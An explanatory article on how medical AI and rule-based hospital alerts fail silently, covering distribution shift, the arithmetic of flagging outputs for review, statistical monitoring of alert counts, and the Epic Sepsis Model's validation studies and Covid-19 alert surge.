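# Silent failures in medical AI and the flagging of unusual outputs for human review

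## What a silent failure is and what a flag can do about it

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses patient data to produce something a clinician can act on, such as a warning, a reading of a scan or a suggested dose. A silent failure occurs when the software gives a wrong output or stops working without anything alerting the people who rely on it. For example, a report of "no bleeding" for a scan that shows a bleed looks just like a correct report. A frozen screen is not a silent failure, because somebody notices it and calls for help.

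One common safeguard is to flag outputs that look unusual or doubtful, which means marking them for a person to check. How much protection flags give depends on what they actually measure and on some arithmetic that most people find surprising at first.

The simplest systems are rule-based alerts, which are messages to a clinician about a patient, triggered by rules that programmers write by hand. If a doctor orders penicillin for a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy, an alert appears on the screen. A risk score turns a patient's data into a probability, such as the probability of dying during a hospital stay. An image reader looks for a finding in a picture, such as bleeding inside the skull on a CT scan. A treatment recommender suggests what to do. *To warrant clinical adoption AI models require a multi-faceted implementation evaluation* gives the example of software that predicts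 the need for fluids or vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) in intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to generate text, can summarise a long patient record before an appointment.

Apart from the hand-written rules, these systems mostly learn their behaviour from past cases, their training data. They are no longer rare. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed 1,016 AI-enabled medical devices by March 2025.

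### One wrong output, or a system that has decayed

A silent failure can be a single error or a fault in the whole system. For example, a program that reads scans may pass one as clear when it shows a bleed, even though it reads the other scans that day correctly and nothing about it has changed. In a system fault, the error rate has gradually risen since installation, or part of the system has stopped running, while the remaining outputs look the same as before. A flag can address a single error, but a system fault requires an alarm, a warning that the system as a whole may have gone wrong, which has to come from comparing many cases over time.

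Guan and colleagues describe how a system's performance can decay when it moves to a hospital unlike the one that supplied its training data, or when the hospital where it is already used changes. Unlike a sharp drop, which might attract attention, a gradual decline may go unnoticed unless someone measures performance continuously. They call this slow decline a "soft failure" and distinguish it from a "hard failure", in which one bad input, such as an extreme laboratory value or an unreadable image, leads to a confident but wrong prediction.

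Measuring a model's performance is hard because the usual summary figures can hold steady while an important part of that performance gets worse. Guan and colleagues cite a study that followed seven models for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, over nine years. The models kept ranking patients correctly from lower to higher risk, but their calibration decayed, meaning that the stated probabilities drifted away from how often the injury occurred. A hospital that checked only the ranking would have missed this, and a doctor who treated patients above a fixed risk would have treated the wrong number of people.

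The obvious check is to compare a model's outputs with labels, the later-confirmed truth about each case. But labels after release are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable", as Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. The labels for a model that predicts death within a year arrive a year later. Ethics and cost rule out biopsying thousands of apparently healthy people to confirm that their scans were clear, so a false reassurance tends to get its label only when the patient comes back ill, perhaps to a different hospital.

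Some systems change the outcome they predict. Suppose a risk score warns of sepsis and a nurse calls a doctor, who gives the patient antibiotics early enough to prevent it. The record then shows a warning and no sepsis, which looks like a false positive. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, point out that such a model can seem to get worse even when its performance is stable. They add that the ground truth is sometimes "dubious" and far from a gold standard. For treatment recommendations, part of the ground truth is always missing, because no one can observe what a different dose would have done to the same patient.

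### What changes between building and use

Much of the decay comes from distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used to build a system and the data it receives in use. The patients can change, as when a model trained on elderly people is used on a younger group, an example from Guan and colleagues. Equipment can change too. In an example from Dolin and colleagues, a hospital adopts a new laboratory test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, and the new results are not comparable with the old ones. The danger a disease poses can also change. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes a model that was trained to predict death from Covid-19 before there was a vaccine and would badly overestimate the risk afterwards. Clinical practice changes when new guidelines alter the link between symptoms and outcomes. Software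 changes when, for example, a hospital moves to a new record system that reports laboratory results in different units.

Statisticians classify these shifts differently, in a way that shows what a monitor can detect without labels. X stands for the data the system takes in and Y for the true answer.

- In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same: younger patients arrive, but a given set of findings still means what it meant.
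- In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same: more people have influenza in winter, though each case looks like a summer one.
- In concept shift, P(Y | X) changes while P(X) stays the same: the same findings now call for a different answer.

A program that monitors only the incoming data can detect covariate shift, and usually label shift too, because when more patients are sick, more records look like those of sick patients. It can't detect pure concept shift, in which the correct answers for given inputs change but the distribution of inputs doesn't. Monitoring the outputs doesn't help either, because an unchanged model computes them from the inputs, so their distribution also stays the same. Concept shift can be detected only by using labels that give the new correct answers.

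The opposite problem is false alarms. Inputs can change a lot without doing any harm, and Andersen and colleagues call the relation between such changes and actual performance "highly unpredictable". Dolin and colleagues therefore propose one statistical test for whether the data have changed between two periods, and a separate test for whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance that the hospital sets in advance, based on what would matter clinically. The second test requires labels.

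### Unusual, uncertain and wrong are different things

An unusual input, an uncertain model, a wrong output and an unusual recommendation are four different things, and any of them can occur without the others. People also confuse them when they describe flagging as "catching the odd cases". A system that recommends antibiotics for pneumonia can serve as an example.

Suppose a 103-year-old patient is older than anyone in the training data. The system confidently recommends the standard drug, which is right for her. Only the input is unusual. It is called an out-of-distribution input because it is unlike the cases in the training data.

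A 60-year-old man has an illness for which the choice between two standard drugs is borderline. The training data include hundreds of similar patients, and doctors were split about evenly on which drug to give them. The system assigns 51% probability to one drug and 49% to the other, and recommends the first, which works. The model is uncertain, but nothing else is wrong.

A third patient has nothing unusual in her record, and the system recommends, with high confidence, the drug that nearly all similar patients receive. She is allergic to it, but the allergy is noted in a paper letter that nobody typed into the record. The output is therefore wrong but looks normal.

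For a fourth patient, again an ordinary one, the system confidently recommends five days of treatment in a hospital where doctors have always written ten. Five days is enough. This is an unusual recommendation, an output that is rare among past decisions for similar patients. (A system that merely imitated this hospital's prescriptions would hardly produce it with confidence; one built on outcomes or on newer guidelines might.)

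Suppose we add detectors to this example. An anomaly score measures how far a case or an action departs from a reference set of past ones. It flags the woman of 103 when computed on the patient and the five-day course when computed on the action. A confidence score is a number attached to one output that is meant to be lower when the output is more likely to be wrong. It flags the borderline man. All three flags are on correct outputs, and the allergic patient, the only one in danger, is not flagged.

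The example is contrived. In practice the four properties overlap, and flagging is worth doing because unusual inputs and uncertain predictions tend to accompany errors. The strength of that link has to be measured for each system, and it can be weak. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. They scored each picture by how far the network's internal representation of it lay from those of the training pictures. The score ranked a random dog as more unusual than a random picture of a familiar kind only 53.7% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The training task didn't require the features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the network represented dogs much as it represented cats.

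Li and colleagues conclude that the standard methods do not test what people use them to find out, which is whether an input comes from somewhere new. Distance-based methods check whether an input produces unfamiliar internal features, and confidence-based methods check whether the model is uncertain which of its known labels applies. A model can be uncertain about a familiar input and confident about an unfamiliar one. The study used everyday photographs, so the figure of 0.537 does not measure the performance of any particular medical device. The argument still applies to medical AI, because a classifier trained only to separate pneumonia from healthy lungs did not need to learn the features of a collapsed lung.

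### The arithmetic of flagging

Even a fairly good detector can flag more correct outputs than wrong ones, because most outputs are correct. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 (2%) are wrong, and a detector flags 70% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the correct ones.

The flag catches 140 of the 200 wrong outputs and misses 60. It also flags 980 of the 9,800 correct outputs, so reviewers receive 1,120 flagged outputs, of which 140 are wrong.

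The catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that are flagged, is 70%. The flag precision, the share of flagged outputs that are wrong, is 140 out of 1,120, or 12.5%. The residual error rate, the share of unflagged outputs that are wrong, is 60 out of 8,880, or about 0.7%.

In general, with an error rate e, a catch rate c and a share f of correct outputs flagged by mistake:

flag precision = ce / (ce + f(1 − e))

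residual error rate = (1 − c)e / ((1 − c)e + (1 − f)(1 − e))

Only 12.5% of the flagged outputs are wrong, so seven of every eight flags waste the reviewer's time. At three minutes a flag, reviewing all 1,120 takes 56 hours. But a reviewer who checked 1,120 outputs at random would find about 22 wrong ones instead of 140, so the detector makes the work more than six times as productive. It also reduces the error rate among outputs that pass without review from one in 50 to about one in 150. Whether that is good enough depends on how errors affect patients, which these figures don't measure.

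Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which an output is flagged. The middle row of the table shows the earlier example, and the other two rows use invented but plausible figures for the same detector.

| Threshold | Wrong outputs caught | Correct outputs flagged | Total flags | Flag precision | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80 (40%) | 196 (2%) | 276 | 29.0% | 1.2% |
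| Middle | 140 (70%) | 980 (10%) | 1,120 | 12.5% | 0.7% |
| Loose | 180 (90%) | 2,940 (30%) | 3,120 | 5.8% | 0.3% |

Each step down the table catches more errors but requires more flags for each additional error caught. Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one adds 844 flags and catches 60 more errors, or about 14 flags per error. Moving from middle to loose adds 2,000 flags and catches 40 more errors, or 50 flags per error. Researchers show this trade-off with a risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate among the outputs a system keeps against the share it keeps. No threshold gives both high precision and a very low residual error rate. Achieving both requires a better detector, whose scores separate correct outputs from incorrect ones more cleanly.

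This also assumes that reviewers correct every wrong output they see. That is optimistic, because people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence they would otherwise have taken into account.

Precision can also rise when the system gets worse. Suppose the system decays until 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs are wrong, while the detector stays exactly as good as before. It now catches 700 errors and flags 900 correct outputs, so precision climbs from 12.5% to about 44%. To the reviewers the detector seems to have improved, but 300 errors remain among the 8,400 outputs that nobody checks, and the residual error rate has risen from 0.7% to 3.6%. Andersen and colleagues found one proposed correction for precision's dependence on how common the target is, called lift, which divides precision by the base rate. In this example, lift falls from 6.25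 to about 4.4. However, computing it requires the base rate of errors, which can't be determined from the flags alone.

Someone therefore has to review unflagged outputs too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) says that when an AI "judge" checks another program's outputs, clinicians should review samples of what it accepts as well as what it rejects, because the judge may be unable to detect the harm in question. The samples cannot be small, because if 0.7% of unflagged outputs are wrong, a random sample of 300 contains about two errors on average, and roughly one such sample in eight contains none.

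### How little anyone has studied this in live use

Hospitals could in principle report these figures for the systems they run, but few have. Andersen and colleagues searched the literature up to November 2023 for methods of monitoring clinical AI that specified a metric or a statistical procedure. From 13,329 distinct records they kept 39 sources. A third of these were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Only nine reported testing or using the method in a clinic. The one guideline they found gave limited help on which numbers to compute.

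Later reviews have found much the same. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) covers 25 reviews published up to February 2026 and finds that they almost always recommend monitoring but seldom document it in routine care. This is only partly independent confirmation, since Andersen's nine out of 39 is among the paper's main pieces of evidence. The paper also cites a 2025 review of shifts over time, by Silva and colleagues, in which no included study had evaluated a model in active clinical use. The evidence is somewhat better for shadow trials, in which a system runs on live cases without showing its outputs to the treating clinicians. The paper cites a review that gathered 75 such evaluations.

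The same lead author's group then reviewed the primary studies in *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026). They screened 628 records and included 18 studies, only some of which followed a system that was guiding care. The direct evidence came mostly from rich countries and leaned towards radiology. The review excluded regulatory databases, vendors' documents and hospitals' internal reports, so there may well be more monitoring than anyone has published. However, Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after release, which is a reason to doubt that there is a great deal more. None of the 18 studies was a prospective interventional trial, so a hospital choosing between ways of monitoring has no trial evidence from this review on whether any of them helps patients.

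## Hospital alerts that stopped firing without anyone noticing

When a rule-based alert fails, investigators can often trace the failure to the exact condition in the rule. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) does this for four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

### The thyroid alert

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, often makes the thyroid gland underactive and occasionally makes it overactive. The hospital wanted every patient on the drug to have a thyroid test once a year. Its programmers wrote an alert that suggested a test when a patient had taken amiodarone for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year.

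The rule identified amiodarone by an internal code, 40. In November 2009 the code in the record system changed to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. Patients already on the drug still had the old code in their records, so the alert kept firing for them, but it could not fire for anyone who started the drug later.

For the first year this made no difference, because new patients would not have qualified for the alert yet. Then the daily number of alerts slowly fell as some existing patients stopped taking amiodarone and new patients started. A doctor treating one of the new patients saw no thyroid reminder, just as they would for a patient whose test was up to date.

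Adam Wright discovered the problem by accident in February 2013, more than three years after the change. He was demonstrating the record system for a comparison of vendors' products and picked the thyroid alert as an example. It didn't fire for several test patients who had been on amiodarone for over a year and had never had a thyroid test. The hospital fixed the rule the next day.

Wright and colleagues estimated the number of missing alerts by fitting a linear model to the daily counts from normal periods, allowing for growth over time and quieter weekends. The model predicted 33,293 alerts for the period of the fault, but only 23,519 fired, so about 9,774 (29%) were missing. The number of patients affected is probably smaller, because the same patient can trigger an alert many times.

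### Three more malfunctions and a survey

The team then graphed the firing history of all 201 active alerts and checked the graphs by eye. One alert, which suggested the lead tests that Massachusetts law requires for two-year-olds, stood out immediately. Its firing had slowed abruptly in 2009, stopped, and started again in 2011, while the matching alerts for children aged one, three and four had continued as usual.

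The manual change log showed no edit to this rule since 2006, and a software fault had made the automatic log unreliable, so the team restored old backup tapes to find the cause. The tapes showed that someone had added conditions on the child's sex and smoking status to the rule, apparently by mistake. Neither condition had a value to match, so both were always false and the alert could never fire. Someone later removed the conditions, again without recording the change. An estimated 176,708 alerts failed to fire over 850 days.

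The other two malfunctions produced too many alerts. A software upgrade that included some code cleanup caused a burst of 1,240,017 alerts, when the model predicted 380,835. The record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled with reminders to order mammograms and Pap smears. The other malfunction affected an alert that recommended antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin, for patients with coronary artery disease who were not taking one. The alert relied on a separate service that sorted drugs into classes. After a server restart, that service reported that the antiplatelet classes were empty, so the alert also fired for patients who were already taking aspirin. It fired 94,343 times in 19 days, compared with an expected 24,751.

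Users reported both of these faults almost immediately, although tracing the cause of the second took several weeks. Nobody reported the thyroid fault for over three years. People notice an absurd reminder because it interrupts them. They notice a missing one only if they remember that it should have appeared, and they may not, since reminders are for things people tend to forget.

Wright and colleagues also used a professional mailing list to survey chief medical information officers, who oversee clinical software at their hospitals. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction, and 19 had them at least once a year. When asked how they found malfunctions, 24 mentioned reports from users, nine ongoing testing and six reviews of alert performance. None was totally confident that existing procedures would stop every malfunction before it reached users.

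The survey can't show how common malfunctions are across American hospitals, because respondents chose to take part, and officers who had seen malfunctions may have been more willing to answer. Respondents could also report only malfunctions that somebody had found, which biases the results in the other direction and probably exaggerates the role of user reports.

### Control limits and cumulative sums

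Both alerts that stopped firing showed signs of failure in their daily counts, which a program could have checked. The program would first calculate an expected count for each day from the alert's history, its long-term growth and the day of the week, as the Brigham team's model did.

Suppose a hospital expects 40 alerts on a given weekday. If the alerts arise independently of one another, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, here about 6.3. A control chart plots the daily counts between two control limits, usually three standard deviations either side of the expected value:

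lower limit = 40 − 3 × √40 ≈ 21

upper limit = 40 + 3 × √40 ≈ 59

A count outside these limits raises an alarm. If the alert stopped completely, the alarm would go off on the first day. But if a fault removed only a quarter of the alerts, the average would drop to 30 a day, which is well inside the limits, and a typical day would pass unnoticed. Only about one day in 18 would, by chance, have 21 or fewer alerts and raise the alarm.

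A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small shortfalls over successive days. With x for the day's count and an allowance of 3 for ordinary variation, the running total S is:

S today = max(0, S yesterday + 40 − 3 − x)

If the count stays at 30, the total grows by 7 a day and reaches 35 on the fifth day, passing the threshold of 30 and setting off the alarm. When the alert is working normally, the allowance lowers the total by 3 on an average day, and the total can't go below zero, so random variation rarely builds up.

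Under a standard approximation that treats the counts as normally distributed, this chart would give a false alarm about once every 600 days. A hospital that monitored 200 such alerts would therefore get a false alarm roughly every three days. Raising the threshold to 45 would reduce this to about one a month across all 200, but the chart would then detect the drop to 30 on the seventh day instead of the fifth. Real counts also tend to vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, partly because one patient can trigger the same alert several times in a visit, so a hospital should estimate the spread from its own records.

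Cumulative sums are already used to monitor prescriptions. *Detecting change in comparison to peers in NHS prescribing data* describes a version for Britain's National Health Service that compares each practice with all the others. It detects small, lasting changes that a standard control chart would miss, and its thresholds rise automatically where the data are noisy. The Brigham lead alert also had peers, the alerts for children of other ages, and a program that compared all four would have had a good chance of identifying the one that stopped.

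### Change-point models and the slow decline

A cumulative sum needs a reference value, such as the 40 in the example. Liu, Wright and Hauskrecht point out in *Change-Point Detection Method for Clinical Decision Support System Rule Monitoring* that this makes the method hard to apply to alert counts, whose normal level drifts. They instead used a change-point model, which tests whether the average shifted at some point in a recent stretch of data.

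Their program first removes the weekly pattern from the counts. It then takes the last 14 days and considers each possible day c on which a change could have happened. For each one, it compares how well two averages, one before c and one from c onwards, explain the data with how well a single average does:

score = the largest value, over all c, of log L(two averages, split at c) − log L(one average)

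L is the likelihood, the probability of the observed counts under each description. A high score means that a break somewhere in the fortnight explains the counts much better than no break. The model also allows for occasional extreme days, so that one unusual day does not look like a lasting change.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 rules with 22 known changes. At almost any given rate of false alarms, it detected the changes sooner than three existing methods. The researchers also created artificial changes of different sizes in the counts of four other rules. The method did best when the counts doubled or halved. When the counts fell by only a sixth, every method came closer to random guessing, and the new method's lead was no longer statistically significant.

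This is a problem for an alert that fades as slowly as the thyroid one did, because its decline over any fortnight was probably far smaller than the usual variation between days. A cumulative sum has the same problem if the program keeps updating its reference value. Suppose an alert starts at 40 a day and its daily count drops by one each month. If the program uses last month's average as the reference, the shortfall is always one, which is within the allowance of 3, so the alert can fade almost to nothing without raising an alarm. If the program keeps 40 as the reference, the total passes 30 at the start of the fifth month. However, a fixed reference also raises an alarm when doctors simply prescribe less of the drug.

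Ray, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Using statistical anomaly detection models to find clinical decision support malfunctions*, ran six detectors on four alerts with known malfunctions, including the lead and thyroid alerts. Five detectors (three change-point models, the ARIMA forecasting model and a seasonal outlier test) found the anomalies in the lead alert and in an alert about pneumococcal vaccination for adults with weakened immune systems. The sixth, the change-point method E-Divisive with Median, found the anomaly in the thyroid alert.

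The likely explanation is that the two alerts failed differently. The lead alert's count dropped abruptly, so the days before and after the break were very different. The thyroid alert's count fell gradually over about two years, with no clear before and after. Medians may have helped the sixth detector because a few extreme days hardly change them, which makes a small but lasting difference between two long periods easier to see. A hospital would be unwise to choose one detector as the best from these results, because there were few alerts and the researchers already knew that each had failed. A detector in daily use would mostly monitor alerts that work.

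### What a search of 226 alerts found in Oregon

The Brigham had built its own record system, so it was unclear whether hospitals with commercial software had the same trouble. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, checked five years of data from 226 alert rules at Oregon Health and Science University, which uses Epic's commercial software. One researcher inspected graphs of the data and picked out 21 rules with suspicious patterns. The team found that four had malfunctioned and eight had innocent explanations, but could not classify the other nine.

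Neither users nor analysts had previously noticed any of the four malfunctions. One alert made sure that doctors ordered the blood thinner enoxaparin through a particular form. It nearly stopped firing after routine maintenance put a different record for the drug on the list doctors searched. A reminder to give influenza vaccinations before discharge stayed off for two winters because the analyst who normally reactivated it was on leave. An alert about missing height measurements, which staff need to calculate chemotherapy doses, stopped when the record system retired the department it was tied to. The fourth alert, about drugs for coronary artery disease, began firing about twice as often on the day someone edited it.

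Four malfunctions in 8,300 alert-months (an alert-month is one alert active for one month) is slightly more than one a year for a hospital with 200 alerts. The true rate may well be higher, since some of the nine unexplained cases could also be malfunctions and the inspection may have missed others.

Kassakian and colleagues also tried control charts, which suited only 154 of the rules because the others lacked a stable enough history. Besides the three-sigma limit, they tested for runs of low, high or steadily changing counts. The charts flagged 18 of the 19 suspicious rules among these 154, a sensitivity of 95%. They also flagged 44 rules that had looked normal to the inspector, so the precision was 29% (18 of 62).

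Those two percentages measure agreement with a person looking at graphs, and most of the patterns they picked out were not confirmed malfunctions. According to the paper, the charts detected three of the four confirmed malfunctions, so only about 5% of the 62 alarms led to one. The real share could be higher, because nobody investigated the 44 extra rules. Each alarm can also take a lot of work to resolve. The software overwrote old versions of a rule when someone edited it, and the team was sometimes looking for the cause of a change from five years earlier. They suspected that alarms raised in near real time would have been much easier to explain.

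Hospitals can also test each alert directly. Wright and colleagues recommend testing both new and existing rules in the live system after any change to decision support and after major upgrades. Kassakian and colleagues doubt that hospitals can do this after every change elsewhere in the record system, because there are too many. Automated test patients could reduce the work, but they can miss failures. A test patient whose amiodarone prescription dated from before November 2009 would have carried the old code, so the thyroid alert would have passed the test every day.

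### What a normal count can hide

A count of the patients for whom an alert fired doesn't show whether they were the right ones. If a rule stops firing for 10 patients who need it and starts firing for 10 who don't, the total stays the same. Even a normal rate can be little reassurance. The coronary alert in Oregon eventually fell back to just below its old rate, and nobody could explain either the rise or the fall.

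Monitoring also can't detect a fault that was there from the beginning, because the faulty counts become the baseline. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions, some of which involved alerts that wrongly stayed silent. A common cause was that the lists behind the rules included routes by which a drug doesn't reach the whole body, as with a skin cream. If a list has contained such an error since the alert's first day, the alert's count will look steady. A poorly designed alert can also have a steady count. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* gives the example of an alert about suicidal patients that fired because of a diagnosis such as depression on a patient's long-term problem list, whatever the reason for the current admission.

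The same charts can monitor machine-learning tools. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends using them to separate ordinary variation from changes that have a specific cause, and investigating when an alarm sounds. A hospital could chart the share of brain scans that a bleed-detection program marks as positive each day. If that share suddenly dropped from 8% to 2%, the chart would show it within days on a busy service. But if the program began to miss half of the real bleeds and wrongly marked an equal number of healthy scans, the share would stay at 8%. Tests for changed inputs might pick up the cause, and outlier detection on individual treatment orders can catch some odd decisions that a daily total hides, but someone has to check the scans to find the missed bleeds.

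## The sepsis score and the pandemic: when the patients change

Most of the alert failures in Boston and Oregon began when somebody changed the software or the data behind it. A risk score can also fail when its software stays the same but the patients change. This happened in spring 2020 to the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to find patients who were developing sepsis. The score had performed poorly even before the pandemic, for reasons that an ordinary accuracy check could easily miss.

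### What the score missed before the pandemic

Epic Systems, whose record software more than half of American hospitals use, released the model in 2018. It is a logistic regression, which multiplies each item in a patient's record by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built it on more than 400,000 patient encounters from three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes.

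Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis score on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or about 7%. The main measure was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the score ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. The Michigan team measured 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

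With an alert threshold of 6, the score raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%), and 843 of those stays involved sepsis. The precision was therefore 12%, and staff would have to evaluate about eight patients to find one case. Some accounts give 15 patients instead of eight, a figure the journal corrected in *Errors in Table 2 and Results* (2021). The score missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, 67% of the total. Among the 31,484 stays without an alert, 5.4% involved sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all stays, so a doctor could learn very little from the absence of an alert.

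Many of the correct alerts were also of little use. Only 183 of the patients the score identified had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study and argued that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts, but the model would have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed. It would not have changed the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

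Michigan's result was in line with those from other hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 cases and reported a pooled estimate of 0.65, but results varied widely between sites. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

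### What Covid-19 did to the alerts

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 admission, the University of Michigan's hospital paused the sepsis alerts because nurses had reported too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, using the same threshold of 6 and counting at most one alert per patient per day.

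| Week | Patients in the hospitals | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first Covid-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Cancelled operations explain part of the increase, but not all of it. When hospitals cancelled planned operations, healthier patients stayed at home and the average patient on the wards was sicker. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts would have come from 6,634 patients, a share of 14%. The actual share was 21%.

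The table also shows why a hospital should chart the share of patients with an alert as well as the number of alerts. One week after the first case, the daily number of alerts was still normal because the share of patients with an alert had risen while the number of patients was falling.

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes the Michigan shutdown as a case of distribution shift that altered the link between fever and bacterial sepsis. Before the pandemic, a fever in a hospital patient was fairly good evidence of a bacterial infection, but in April 2020 it was often a sign of Covid-19. This change in what a fever indicated is called concept shift, and it coincided with a large change in the patients themselves.

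Wong and colleagues counted alerts but did not check them against diagnoses, so it is unknown how much the score's accuracy fell. They point out that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time, and that more than a quarter of hospital patients in the first wave went to intensive care or died. Some of the extra alerts may have been for patients who were deteriorating, though often from a disease that the hospital's procedures for bacterial sepsis did not fit.

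Michigan could act quickly because a committee governed its clinical AI and could switch the model off. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired that committee, recommend that clinicians report when a model's predictions clash with their judgement or when something about their practice has recently changed. The committee should make reporting easy and tell whoever reported a problem what it did about it. Reporting worked when the score produced too many alerts, but nurses would have had much more trouble noticing if it had started to miss more cases.

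### Treatment changes the record

A hospital could try to measure the damage by comparing scores with later diagnoses. For sepsis, this comparison can overstate or understate the damage, because the doctors who see the alerts influence the diagnoses.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would develop sepsis without intervention, and that a score raises an alert for 200 patients, including 60 of the 100. Its sensitivity, the share of cases it finds, is 60%, and its precision is 30%. If doctors respond to the alerts and prevent sepsis in half of those 60 patients, the records will contain 30 cases with an alert and 40 without one. Sensitivity will then appear to be 43% and precision 15%, and both would appear lower still if treatment were more effective.

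An alert can also create the diagnosis that seems to confirm it. Researchers often label cases with the Sepsis-3 criteria, which count an infection as suspected when a doctor has ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and the patient has received antibiotics. If the patient's organs are also failing, the case counts as sepsis. Suppose that nobody prevents any sepsis in the example, but the alerts lead doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for 40 of the other 140 patients, and those 40 have organs failing for some other reason. The apparent precision rises to 50% and the apparent sensitivity to 71%. A patient with sepsis whom nobody treats never gets the label, so never counts as a missed case.

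In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) call actions that doctors take to prevent a predicted outcome "confounding medical interventions". They propose using causal inference, a set of methods for estimating what would have happened without the treatment. These estimates are only as good as the record of why doctors treated some patients and not others. A shadow trial would avoid the problem because staff wouldn't see the scores and so couldn't react to them, but hospitals that already depend on the alerts are reluctant to turn them off for a test.

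### Scoring the predictions made before treatment

A sepsis score can also look better than it is when it reflects what the doctor has already done. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture and starts antibiotics, and both go into the record, where they can raise the score. The original Epic model used antibiotics as one of its predictors. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the labels added to the problem because Epic, in developing the model, had defined the onset of sepsis as the time when a clinician intervened.

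Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered. They took the scores the model had already produced for about 77,000 adults at Michigan, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis, and calculated the AUROC with different cut-off times. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) gives most of the results. The AUROC was 0.87 with predictions from the whole stay, 0.62 with only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 with only those from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when Kamran and colleagues left out everything after clinicians had recognised the sepsis.

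This is a severe test, because doctors recognise the obvious cases almost immediately. The patients who contribute many early scores therefore have subtle signs, which any method would find hard to pick out. But these patients would also benefit most from an early warning. A hospital that checked the model with data from the whole stay would have got 0.87 and might well have been satisfied.

Even a prediction made before the official onset of sepsis can be late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and suggested when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before onset as defined by Sepsis-3. They may have been quicker to act on paper than they would be on a busy ward, where the signs of sepsis are harder to pick out.

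### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis score in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

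Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had switched to the updated model. The old model kept running in the background, so the team could compare both on the same patients. The updated model's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the site, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. With thresholds set to find 60% of sepsis cases, the updated model's precision was 13% to 26%, against 7% to 14% for the old one.

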